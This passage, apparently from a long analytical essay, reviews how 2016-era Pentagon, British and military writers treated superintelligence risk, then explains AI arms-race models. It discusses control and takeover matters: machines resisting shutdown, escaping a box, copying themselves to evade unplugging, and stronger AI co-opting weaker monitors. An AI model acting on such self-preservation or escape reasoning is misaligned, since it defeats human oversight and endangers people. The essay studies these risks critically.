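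JASON's members judged that none of the five needed AGI and that ordinary AI research would supply the technology for all of them. The Pentagon could therefore be very enthusiastic about AI while having almost no interest in AGI.

The argument about control still applied to the plan. Smith had warned the White House about systems that decide faster than people can supervise, and gave the race for speed in financial trading as an example. Under the first element of the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon sought the same speed as a military advantage. It had a good reason, because an automatic defence against incoming missiles has to act before an officer can think. But this was a second subject on which the policy people recommended depended on how seriously they took the problem of control, and it arose with existing technology.

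### The questions the Pentagon asked

Welby's office sponsored the JASON study, and its instructions to the panel show that it mainly wanted more capable machines, not reassurance. Robots worked well in tidy, predictable settings but badly in the confused ones where soldiers operate. To build versatile agents, the office wrote, "we must develop the science base" for artificial general intelligence. In three of its four questions, it asked whether the science was ready. The fourth concerned the 2015 open letter on AI research.

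Seventeen speakers briefed the panel on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. They included officials from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, scientists from the armed services' laboratories, Peter Norvig of Google and several academics. Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors in 2014, spoke on the last day about "Prospects for General Intelligence". He was one of the best-informed people worried about superintelligence. In its study, the panel thanked the speakers and said they were not responsible for the findings, but it did not set out Russell's case.

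The questions were long and technical. In plainer words, they and the answers were:

| The Pentagon's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have there been the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way? | Generally no. Progress is still coming one subject at a time. |
| Can machines reason, plan and solve problems in large and uncertain settings? | In some, such as driving in cities, but this does not come from general intelligence. |
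| Do we understand human social thinking well enough to build systems that people trust and that can represent their users' goals? | No on trust. There is considerable potential on representing goals. |
| As the open letter asks, can we trust these agents to perform correctly, and can we verify that they do what we want? | Methods for checking them are immature, and the Pentagon could help to improve them. |

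The study's introduction contains its best-known phrase, that to most computer scientists the "existential threats" people attributed to AI "seem at best uninformed". The study offers no survey to support this. It relies on a panel of prominent researchers at Stanford University, who considered the years up to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The two sides of the debate were closer on the facts than the phrase suggests. Bostrom had never claimed that the threat was imminent. Asked about the study for Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Max Tegmark agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term.

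JASON was also unfair to the open letter. The study's introduction describes the letter as a warning of "dire consequences", then cites Hawking's remark about the end of the human race and Musk's about our biggest existential threat. Neither remark comes from the letter, which called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. The Pentagon had described the letter more accurately in its question to JASON. In answering that question at the back of the study, the panel members conceded most of what the letter's signatories wanted.

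### Modest research and two kinds of autonomy

JASON advised the Pentagon that its research on AGI "should be modest", and that using AI to assist people was much more promising. It gave this advice because AGI was not advancing quickly and the money would do more good elsewhere, not because of safety concerns. The panel considered it obvious that AGI would be important to the Pentagon if it progressed significantly. In that case the same reasoning would favour a large programme, and nothing in the study suggests that the Pentagon should hesitate before starting one.

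The panel was less certain about the slow progress than its summary implies. It noted that successes in AI kept moving the boundary between AI and AGI. Of a picture showing a street scene with an accordion player, the panel said that no existing program could discuss whether a passer-by was about to drop money into the musician's bag, but that deep learning might be able to with enough data on human activities. Deep learning would then have done something that seemed to need general intelligence, without any breakthrough in AGI.

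JASON thought that the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" might be leading the public to confuse two senses of autonomy, free will and rule-following. JASON was right that a sentry robot following its rules is not developing a mind of its own. But the distinction leaves out the kind of system that the argument for danger is about, one that pursues a goal people gave it by means nobody chose. Such a system does more than follow written rules, but it does not need free will.

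JASON described an early example elsewhere in the same study. In reinforcement learning, a computer is given a score to maximise and a set of possible actions, and learns by trial and error what works. DeepMind had used the method on dozens of old Atari video games. The program saw only the screen and the score, and it learned to play about half of the games better than people. It worked out its own strategies for a goal that its developers had set. The program was harmless, but it showed that a machine can pursue a goal in unplanned ways without the kind of autonomy that JASON reserved for AGI. The panel listed reinforcement learning among the fastest-advancing fields.

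### Why nobody could check the machines

For anyone interested in control, the most valuable part of JASON's study is its chapter on why verification and validation were difficult with deep learning. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification (in arms control, it means checking that states keep their promises). Validation means checking that the system does the job its users need.

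With ordinary software, an engineer can read the instructions and trace how they lead to a result. A deep network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers acquired in training, which an engineer cannot interpret in the same way. Two networks trained for the same job, on the same examples in a different order, will end up with different numbers. They may give the same answers in nearly every ordinary case but different answers in rare ones. JASON called a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable", and testing cannot settle it because there are too many inputs to try. A colour photograph of a thousand pixels by a thousand, for example, contains three million separate values, which can be combined in far too many ways to test.

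The panel illustrated this with a photograph of a panda. A trained network identified the animal correctly, with 57.7 per cent confidence. Researchers then calculated which tiny changes to the pixels would push the network most directly towards a different answer, and added them to the picture. The result still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON expected that systems of this size would always have some misclassified pockets of this kind.

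The panel thought that errors a photo-sorting company could tolerate, such as an occasional mislabeled picture, would probably be intolerable in military systems. It called the lack of proper checking a potential obstacle to the Pentagon's use of AI, especially in lethal weapons, and recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into a mature branch of engineering. In the meantime, it suggested treating a deep network as one component of a larger system, in which parts that are easier to check supervise the network.

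These findings support part of the worry that the study's introduction had dismissed. The argument for danger depends on a system having aims that are not quite what people want, and on people being unable to correct them. JASON had found that the builders of much simpler systems could not establish what those systems would do in unfamiliar conditions, and it is hard to see why this should become easier as systems grow more capable. An error such as mistaking a panda for a gibbon is not evidence that superintelligence is possible, or that a superintelligent system would try to gain power. But the finding does undermine the assurance that engineers could confirm beforehand that such a system was safe, if one were ever built.

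The panel treated the existential threat as a public misunderstanding and the difficulty of validating AI systems as an obstacle to buying equipment, and it never connected the two. Its readers tended to notice one or the other. Motherboard put the panel's reassurance about the existential threat in its headline, while the Federation of American Scientists, which first drew public attention to the study, stressed that validation was a major obstacle.

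The study's authority was also limited. It covered only unclassified basic research, and nobody had briefed the panel on the Pentagon's development programmes. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Motherboard that JASON's reports were "purely advisory", though often influential, and served as a reality check for officials. The Defense Department said it considered the reports carefully alongside its own assessments, but did not say it had adopted this one's opinion of existential risk.

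### Britain's committee and the Senate hearing

The British inquiry began because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) drew on 67 written submissions and 12 witnesses, and concentrated on jobs, skills, bias and privacy. It gave general AI a single paragraph. The committee noted that experts disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all, and quoted the warning by Hawking and his colleagues, but reached no verdict. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said more lightly in the press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), that AI had "some way to go" before it matched *Star Wars*.

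The committee's witnesses agreed with JASON that these systems are hard to verify, and added that some keep learning after they enter service, so a robot that passes inspection in January may behave differently in June. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, said there was no clear method for verifying systems that change over time. The committee also reported that DeepMind and Oxford researchers were working on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruption.

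Like the White House, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it too soon for regulations covering the whole field. But it wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would study the ethical and legal effects of recent and potential developments, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. Four groups, including Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute, had jointly proposed something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into IVF. A permanent body suited a danger of unknown timing better than an interagency subcommittee that a new president could dissolve. But the committee could only recommend the commission. It also said little about defence beyond autonomous weapons, for which the British government saw no need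 for new international rules.

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in the US Senate's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. The witnesses included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who had spoken at the White House's workshop in Pittsburgh. The hearing collected testimony but reached no finding, so it is weak evidence of what Congress believed about superintelligence. Donald Trump had already won the presidential election, so the officials who had recommended watching for milestones had about seven weeks left in office.

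## Why did some military writers want it treated as a strategic threat?

Official advisers set superintelligence aside in 2016, but a very small number of writers in military journals thought the armed forces should plan for it. The clearest cases are two articles by three authors, one from 2015 and one from 2017. Even scholars of strategy who took superintelligent machines seriously tended to think they were a distant prospect. In *The Singleton Paradox*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) still saw "no serious military debate" about machines that might take over strategy from people.

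### Sullivan's five premises

The fullest statement of the case is Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan's essay for War Room, which he wrote in his own name rather than the Army's. Sullivan was in the US Army War College's class of 2017 and refers to "Former President Obama", so the essay appeared after 20 January 2017 and probably before he graduated that summer. He quotes what the White House report says about the importance of private companies, but not its advice that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

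Sullivan wanted AI to have a permanent place in national security strategy, alongside nuclear deterrence, epidemics and climate change. He argued from five premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is realistic.
2. People will develop it without limits.
3. It will come from outside the military-industrial complex.
4. Its developers' key interests differ from the state's.
5. Its development will threaten human existence.

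To support the claim that superintelligence is realistic, he predicts that if computing power keeps growing exponentially, in less than thirty years one desktop computer will probably have more processing power than all the human brains in history combined. He doesn't show his calculation, and the forecast fails a simple check. He cites Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Fifteen doublings in thirty years would multiply computing power by about 33,000. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so for a desktop computer to overtake all their brains by 2047, a desktop computer in 2017 would already have needed the power of about three million brains. Even if power doubled every year, the 2017 computer would have needed the power of more than 90 brains.

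The premise could still be true despite this mistake, since a machine might outthink people with far less computing power than that. The bigger problem is the step from computing power to intelligence. Sullivan accepts that a powerful computer is not automatically an intelligent one, but finds it "not difficult to imagine" that extreme processing power could produce sentience or something equivalent, which is not evidence that it would. Sullivan was closer to right about where the technology was going than about how it would get there. Extra computing power did transform AI over the next decade, but only because researchers found methods that could use it, and they ran those methods in data centres, not on desktops.

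His argument about control is the weakest in the essay. He calls the hope of controlling a superintelligence "a logical fallacy" because the technological singularity, his term for an intelligence explosion, is "by definition" an unintended event. But we can't learn what a machine will do from a definition. A laboratory might start an intelligence explosion on purpose, and people often control events that nobody intended, such as fires.

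Sullivan's better argument was that a safe machine would need goals that stayed right under all future conditions, and that no human knows enough to write them. This would be decisive if designers had only one chance to set the goals. But they might instead build a machine that lets people correct it later, which is why Bostrom's institute had asked the White House for research on interrupting AI systems. Nobody knew how to do this for a superintelligence, so Sullivan was justified in calling control very difficult, but not in calling it impossible. He also doubted that people could keep such a machine in a sealed "box", because it might talk its way out. The worry is reasonable, but his evidence for it is the film *Ex Machina* and the television series *Westworld*, which are fiction and don't show what a real machine could do.

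Military planners usually assess an enemy's most likely course of action separately from the most dangerous one. Sullivan concludes that for the singularity they are the same. Later he calls human extinction "a possibility, if not yet a probability", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the worst outcome is also the most likely.

He had a much stronger case for predicting that private companies would build advanced AI first. They had more money and more users than any government programme, he argued, their engineers carried ideas from one firm to the next, and their products improved as more people used them. The last argument was the weakest, because the language models that later led the field got most of their ability from training on existing text before the public used them. The prediction was still correct, as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were ahead of every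 defence ministry by 2026.

Sullivan also argued that these companies were "parochial", meaning that they served their shareholders and not a country. This is true of most large firms, and their owners would die in a human extinction like everyone else. The important conflict of interest is over how much risk to accept, because a company that takes a chance and succeeds keeps much of the profit, but if it fails, the whole world bears the loss. Sullivan inferred that the United States was highly unlikely to be able to steer research away from superintelligence. That went too far, because a government that cannot command a company can still regulate what it sells and restrict the export of the chips it needs.

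Sullivan supports the premise about human existence by describing two ways a machine without malice could destroy humanity. One is competition for resources, as with Musk's strawberry-picking robot. The other is self-protection, which he calls "inherent to any sentient system". He thinks a machine that interpreted a single encounter with a person as a threat to its survival might go to war with everyone, and that trying to unplug it would therefore probably be a mistake.

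The argument does not depend on sentience, because on Bostrom's account a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Since Sullivan based the danger on sentience, readers who think machines can never be sentient may conclude that there is no danger. He also did not explain how the misunderstanding would lead to war. A machine that saw one person as a threat would have easier ways to protect itself than exterminating humanity, such as copying itself to another computer.

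He ends by giving strategy three tasks:

- to define the security risks of AI development
- to shape and control the uses of AI as much as possible
- to hedge against the emergence of an uncontrolled, hostile AI

He names no agency to carry them out and no budget. His proposal to control the uses of AI is hard to reconcile with his claim that control is a fallacy, although a government could still restrict the weaker systems that come before superintelligence. Hedging is his most distinctive proposal, but he doesn't say what it would involve. It might mean keeping part of the power grid able to run without networked computers. That would help against a less capable system that had escaped control, but probably not for long against the superintelligence he describes.

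### Machines without malice

Randy Eshelman and Douglas Derrick had made a more careful version of the case two years before Sullivan, in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines* (2015), published in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They began with computer worms such as ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world in 2000. The worms did serious damage by following simple goals that people had given them, without any hostility or politics of their own. Eshelman and Derrick asked what would happen if such software could adapt, and if its abilities soon exceeded those of its developers.

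For an answer, they turned to Stephen Omohundro, a researcher who had set out an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis in 2008 and included efficiency among the aims that most systems would share. As practical examples, they suggested that a system might shut down an electricity grid that it classed as spare but that people relied on, or manipulate financial markets to pay for satellite bandwidth.

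The comparison with worms supports only part of this argument. It shows that software can do harm without any intent of its own, but a worm follows the code its author wrote and does not devise new methods. Another of their examples, the Heartbleed bug of 2014, was a programming mistake that did no harm until someone exploited it.

Eshelman and Derrick made a stronger argument about institutions. US Cyber Command had orders to defend military networks against any attacker, but in practice, they wrote, it was fixated on human hackers, hostile states and terrorist groups. An artificial agent that nobody had sent would fit none of those categories. They asked the Defense Department to set up a working group on goal-driven agents to study American and allied research and report to officials. They also wanted research on how to express ethics in a form that machines could use. They said they did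 not intend to be alarmist and that general AI might never arrive. A working group would have cost almost nothing, so the recommendation made sense even if the danger was unlikely.

### Strategy without human psychology

Kenneth Payne, who taught in the Defence Studies Department at King's College London, and Kareem Ayoub, an AI researcher at Oxford, approached the subject through the theory of strategy. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published their article online in late 2015 and in print in 2016. Human psychology shapes strategy at every level. Leaders misjudge risks, agree too readily with their colleagues and go on fighting because they cannot bear the thought that their men died for nothing. A machine would not share these habits, so Ayoub and Payne expected AI to change how strategy works as well as the weapons used to carry it out. They thought it would soon disrupt existing balances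 of power.

They expected narrow AI, not superintelligence, to be the cause. *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (Payne, 2016) summarised the article as saying that the military effects were far more likely to come from narrow systems that organise supplies, make sense of huge data sets, or fly and drive, and that general AI was a more distant prospect.

Even narrow systems raised a problem of control. Payne (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, explained it through mission command, the British military principle that a commander states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The principle works because a human subordinate can usually guess what the commander would want when something unexpected happens. But commanders often discover how much violence they will accept for a given objective only once the fighting starts. Payne imagined a machine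 that must choose during a battle between sacrificing a friendly soldier and killing two people who are probably civilians, using priorities that someone would have had to set in advance.

An officer could keep a person involved in each decision, but the delay would sacrifice speed, the machine's main advantage. Payne thought this approach a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines did not wait for human approval. He opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because adversaries were unlikely to cooperate and the technology was changing too fast for states to agree on definitions. The commander in his example faces a small version of the problem that worried Bostrom, though the example does not require general intelligence.

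Payne believed that general AI would one day make machines good strategists, "but not yet, or any time soon". He saw AlphaGo's surprising moves as calculation, and doubted that calculating probabilities and learning by trial and error could cope with the ambiguity of the real world. Developers built the language models of 2026 in much the same way, training them to predict likely text and then improving them by reinforcement learning. Those models could do far more than Payne expected of the method.

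Payne was more convincing on what might motivate such a machine. A companion piece, Defence in Depth's *Consciousness and strategy* (2016), argued that human motives come from bodies that die and reproduce, so a machine that had not evolved in this way would have no reason to defend its prestige or favour its relatives. It might never become conscious, in which case it would be "an unreflective executor of whatever goals it was tasked with". Payne therefore expected more danger from a machine that carried out its task without understanding or empathy than from a passionate, self-aware one with its own agenda, though the self-aware machine still worried Sullivan a year later.

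### A small chance of losing everyone

Sullivan thought the strongest argument was that people may not survive if they wrongly assume superintelligence will never come. Allison Berke had already discussed a similar argument in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), her review of books by Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal. She reported Barrat's view that as long as the chance of human-level AI is above zero, people must take its risks seriously. On this view, even a small chance of extinction is more urgent than a nearly certain but limited harm, such as a self-driving car injuring a pedestrian.

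Neither Berke nor Sullivan did the sum behind this reasoning. The expected loss from a risk is the chance that it happens multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so a 1 per cent chance of killing them all comes to 0.01 × 7.4 billion, or 74 million expected deaths. That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. The result depends entirely on the chance that goes in:

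| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5% (the median answer in the 2008 Oxford survey) | 370 million |
| 1% | 74 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 740,000 |
| 1 in a million | 7,400 |
| 1 in a billion | about 7 |

If the chance of superintelligence causing human extinction were one in a million, the expected death toll would be similar to that of a bad earthquake, and a defence ministry could reasonably leave the problem to somebody else. Nobody in 2016 could measure the actual probability. The arithmetic therefore shows that a small chance of extinction can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the chance from superintelligence is large enough to do so.

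The calculation also ignores the period over which the risk is spread. If the 1 per cent covers the 84 years from 2016 to 2100, the expected loss is about 880,000 deaths a year. Road crashes were killing about 1.25 million people a year, so by this count a 1 per cent risk of extinction before 2100 was a somewhat smaller problem than road deaths. This is hard to see in Barrat's comparison, which sets the whole of one risk against a single example of the other.

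Anyone who cares about later generations will object that the count includes only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future lives and leave nobody to rebuild. This is why Bostrom distinguished existential risks from even the worst ordinary disasters. Giving weight to future people can make the expected loss enormous, even at a probability of one in a million, but the answer then depends on a moral judgement that defence ministries do not normally make.

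For a ministry with a budget, the most serious omission is an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. Suppose a programme reduces it by one-hundredth. If the risk was 1 per cent, the programme saves an expected 740,000 lives, and if it was one in a million, it saves 74. A programme that doesn't work saves nobody whatever the risk, and one that brings a dangerous machine closer increases expected deaths. Without some estimate of this effect, the same reasoning would justify spending on any imaginable catastrophe, which is why critics compare it to Pascal's wager. This objection applies less to Eshelman and Derrick's working group than to Sullivan's strategy, because the group was cheap and might have produced the missing estimates.

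Berke replied to Barrat that experts in the 1970s had also expected human-level AI within twenty years, and that the predicted date had kept moving back. Her main argument was that nuclear weapons and space travel had both prompted predictions of catastrophe, and that people had averted the worst through "deliberate and strategic cooperation", technical limits and safeguards. She thought all three books had neglected such precedents.

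This reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because if cooperation averted a disaster, somebody must first have taken the danger seriously enough to cooperate. The precedent therefore supports preparing for superintelligence at least as much as it supports staying calm about it. Berke doubted that engineers could give a machine good values at the start, because programmers who think their code is secure are often surprised by the results, as are parents raising children. She preferred to begin with existing problems, such as what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash or how Apple's assistant Siri should respond to a suicidal user. The White House reached much the same position that October, but both positions face the problem that preparations are slow.

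### From warning to theory of war

Zweibelson later took the argument further than any of these writers. In 2023 he borrowed Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single authority that makes all of a civilisation's most important decisions, and asked what would happen to war if a machine became one. He argued that all existing theories of war come from human minds, so a much more intelligent machine might fight in ways that no general could follow. He complained that military audiences chuckled at killer robots and went back to their immediate business. But he put superintelligent singletons "decades if not centuries away" and called much of the panic about robots exterminating humanity irrational.

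Three years later, Zweibelson (2026) had changed his mind about the timing. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press in February, he expected machines to exceed human ability within a decade and described 2027 to 2030 as possibly the most crucial period humanity would ever face. He proposed a new philosophy of war called "techno-eschatology", after eschatology, or beliefs about the end of the world. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had used "eschatological" for the belief that history is heading towards a final battle, after which there will be no more war. Zweibelson thought AI might bring about such a battle, whether or not anyone believed one was coming.

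He expected the fighting to be hard to recognise. In what he calls a phantasmal war, a machine attacks a society's shared sense of what is real, so that soldiers never leave their barracks. In one of his fictional scenarios, China moves against Taiwan in 2030. Almost overnight, 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist, and those who still do are the ones who rarely use computers or certain social media.

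The scenario makes a vague fear easier to grasp, but it is not evidence that any machine could change millions of people's minds overnight. Zweibelson also says that people might lose such a war without knowing it had happened. If so, no observation could show that he is wrong, and a defence ministry would have nothing to look for.

His definitions are also a problem, because he treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field. Yet elsewhere in the article he writes that the step from AGI to a superintelligent singleton might take less than a year. A reader who accepts his definition has already conceded one of the main disputes in the subject, which is whether that step would be quick, slow or impossible. To make the step plausible, he imagines an AI that writes a competitive doctoral thesis, then copies itself a thousand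 times and puts the copies to work on improving the AI. By late 2026 the best systems had arguably passed that starting point, but none had taken control of a state.

Zweibelson made specific proposals, whereas Sullivan had given almost no detail about his three tasks. He wanted democratic countries to restrict exports of advanced chips, impose sanctions on rivals and protect AI laboratories much better against theft. He thought inspectors might find secret projects by looking for large computing centres, heavy electricity use and concentrations of specialist staff. He also discussed using weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger, untrusted ones, but admitted that a stronger system might win over the ones monitoring it.

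Several of these measures are meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. Zweibelson agreed with the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that a lead of three to six months might be too short to be safe, while one or two years would give the leading country time to proceed carefully. But he also believed that a superintelligence could turn against whoever built it, so winning the race might be as fatal as losing it. A lead would reduce that danger only if the leading country was willing to slow down.

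## Would a race between states increase the danger?

Zweibelson wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that it would have time to be careful. Chinese officials could want the same lead for the same reason, and the two countries can't both have it. If each hurries to get ahead, the race might leave both without the extra time that a lead was meant to provide.

### What a few months could be worth

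Most technological leads do not let a country dominate the world, because rivals copy, buy or steal what they lack. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that AI might be different if the rise from human-level ability to superintelligence were fast enough. If two projects are six months apart and the capability of their systems doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable. Nobody has a scale for measuring capability this way, but the example shows how a small gap in time could become a decisive strategic advantage.

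The leader would also have to keep its advantage, perhaps by using the system to break into rival projects and stop them. Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate in 2016, wrote for Motherboard that whoever launched a superintelligence first would probably have the strongest one indefinitely, because its owners could program it to undermine all the others. He concluded that it should belong exclusively to America. His argument depends on the assumption that people can control the machine, because a country that lost control of its own system would not dominate anyone.

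A government that believes a lead in superintelligence would be decisive has a reason to hurry, even if the belief is false. There are good reasons to doubt it, since AI might improve slowly and a government with brilliant software would still need time to build weapons and factories. But neither that government nor its rivals can test the belief before someone builds superintelligence. A sceptical rival may also speed up, because it sees an opponent spending heavily on a technology with obvious military uses.

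Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

Investors usually have good reason to delay when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible, because they can learn more while they wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. Its argument assumes that the first to reach AGI "will secure a decisive strategic dominance". It therefore helps predict what those who believe this would do, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

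### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, built the best-known mathematical model of such a race, which Bostrom's institute had first issued as a technical report in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

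score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose a level of 0.8, there is an 80 per cent chance that its AI succeeds and a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care which team wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out higher enmities, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

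They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the slower team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the slower team, because that is the chance that its AI will succeed. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The slower team has no reason to overtake if:

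*s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, which is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (*d*/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, that level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If the leader went up to 0.7, it would risk losing, because the slower team could then win with a safety level of almost 0.4, and would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.35 from letting the leader win.

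The same formula gives these chances of disaster for other leads:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The slower team never wins here. The danger comes from the more capable team, which gives up precautions to stay ahead. If both teams had taken full precautions, the same team would have won with no risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before the teams know their capabilities. Each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning whether they all race recklessly or all take care, so recklessness only lowers that payoff. They would all gain from an agreement to be safe, provided they could trust one another to keep it.

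### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. A high maximum means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

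| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, extra teams add danger because the nearest rival is likely to be closer behind the leader. The average lead in this example is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra teams also add danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of five teams then expects to win only a fifth of the time, so its own shortcuts will seldom cause a disaster, but each one still improves its chances of winning. Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

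Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. A team that learns its rival is close has a reason to take risks. Learning that the rival is far behind does less good, because a team can't do more than take full precautions. In the table, two teams without information already take full precautions, so information can only increase the danger. Even so, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

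Much of this depends on assuming that safety is only a disadvantage in the race. That is doubtful for a weapon or a commercial product. Some safety work makes a system more useful, and an army wouldn't want a system that misidentifies its targets. The teams in the model also choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. In the published abstract, Armstrong and colleagues made their practical advice conditional on the results holding up "in more realistic models and analysis".

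Full enmity is also a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction, because a government would have to consider its rival's victory as bad as the death of everyone, including its own citizens. If it thought extinction ten times as bad as losing, enmity would be 0.1 and a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. The most alarming figures therefore require teams that are almost level or leaders with extreme priorities. The teams in the model know exactly what risk they are taking, but real leaders might underestimate it and so behave as if enmity were high.

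### When rivals would hold back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The outcome depends heavily on how costly the states think a catastrophe would be. If both fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and if neither fears it enough, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while a weaker rival races to catch up. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because a state that races may take the risk and gain nothing.

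A simplified calculation shows why self-interest might be enough to stop a state from racing. If racing always ends in either victory or catastrophe, with an 85 per cent chance of victory and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, it is a bad bet when catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Most people would put extinction far above that. But the 15 per cent comes from surveys of researchers, which share many of the weaknesses of the 2008 Oxford survey, and two of the article's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Roussel and colleagues also accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium, because states act on the danger they perceive.

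Hostility also matters for the state that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a lagging state does not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Strong hostility can lead it to use the technology sooner.

Later work has changed the result about information more than any other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that when states learn their rivals' capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close have more reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced system gets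 ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can persist, and when it is high, only restraint can.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The 2016 model gave the opposite result largely because each team chose only once. A team that chooses once can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that keep choosing can use it to detect a broken truce. Real projects run for years, so the newer assumption is more realistic, and secrecy may be more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues suggested. The Pentagon was deliberately maintaining some secrecy. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, quotes Robert Work, then Deputy Defense Secretary, who wanted "our competitors to wonder what's behind the black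 curtain".

Fudenberg and Koh wrote mainly about companies that maximise profits, though they thought their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their conclusion is only partly reassuring, because restraint depends on the players recognising that the risk is high. Two governments that wrongly thought the danger was small could still race into it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the main calculation, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from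 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

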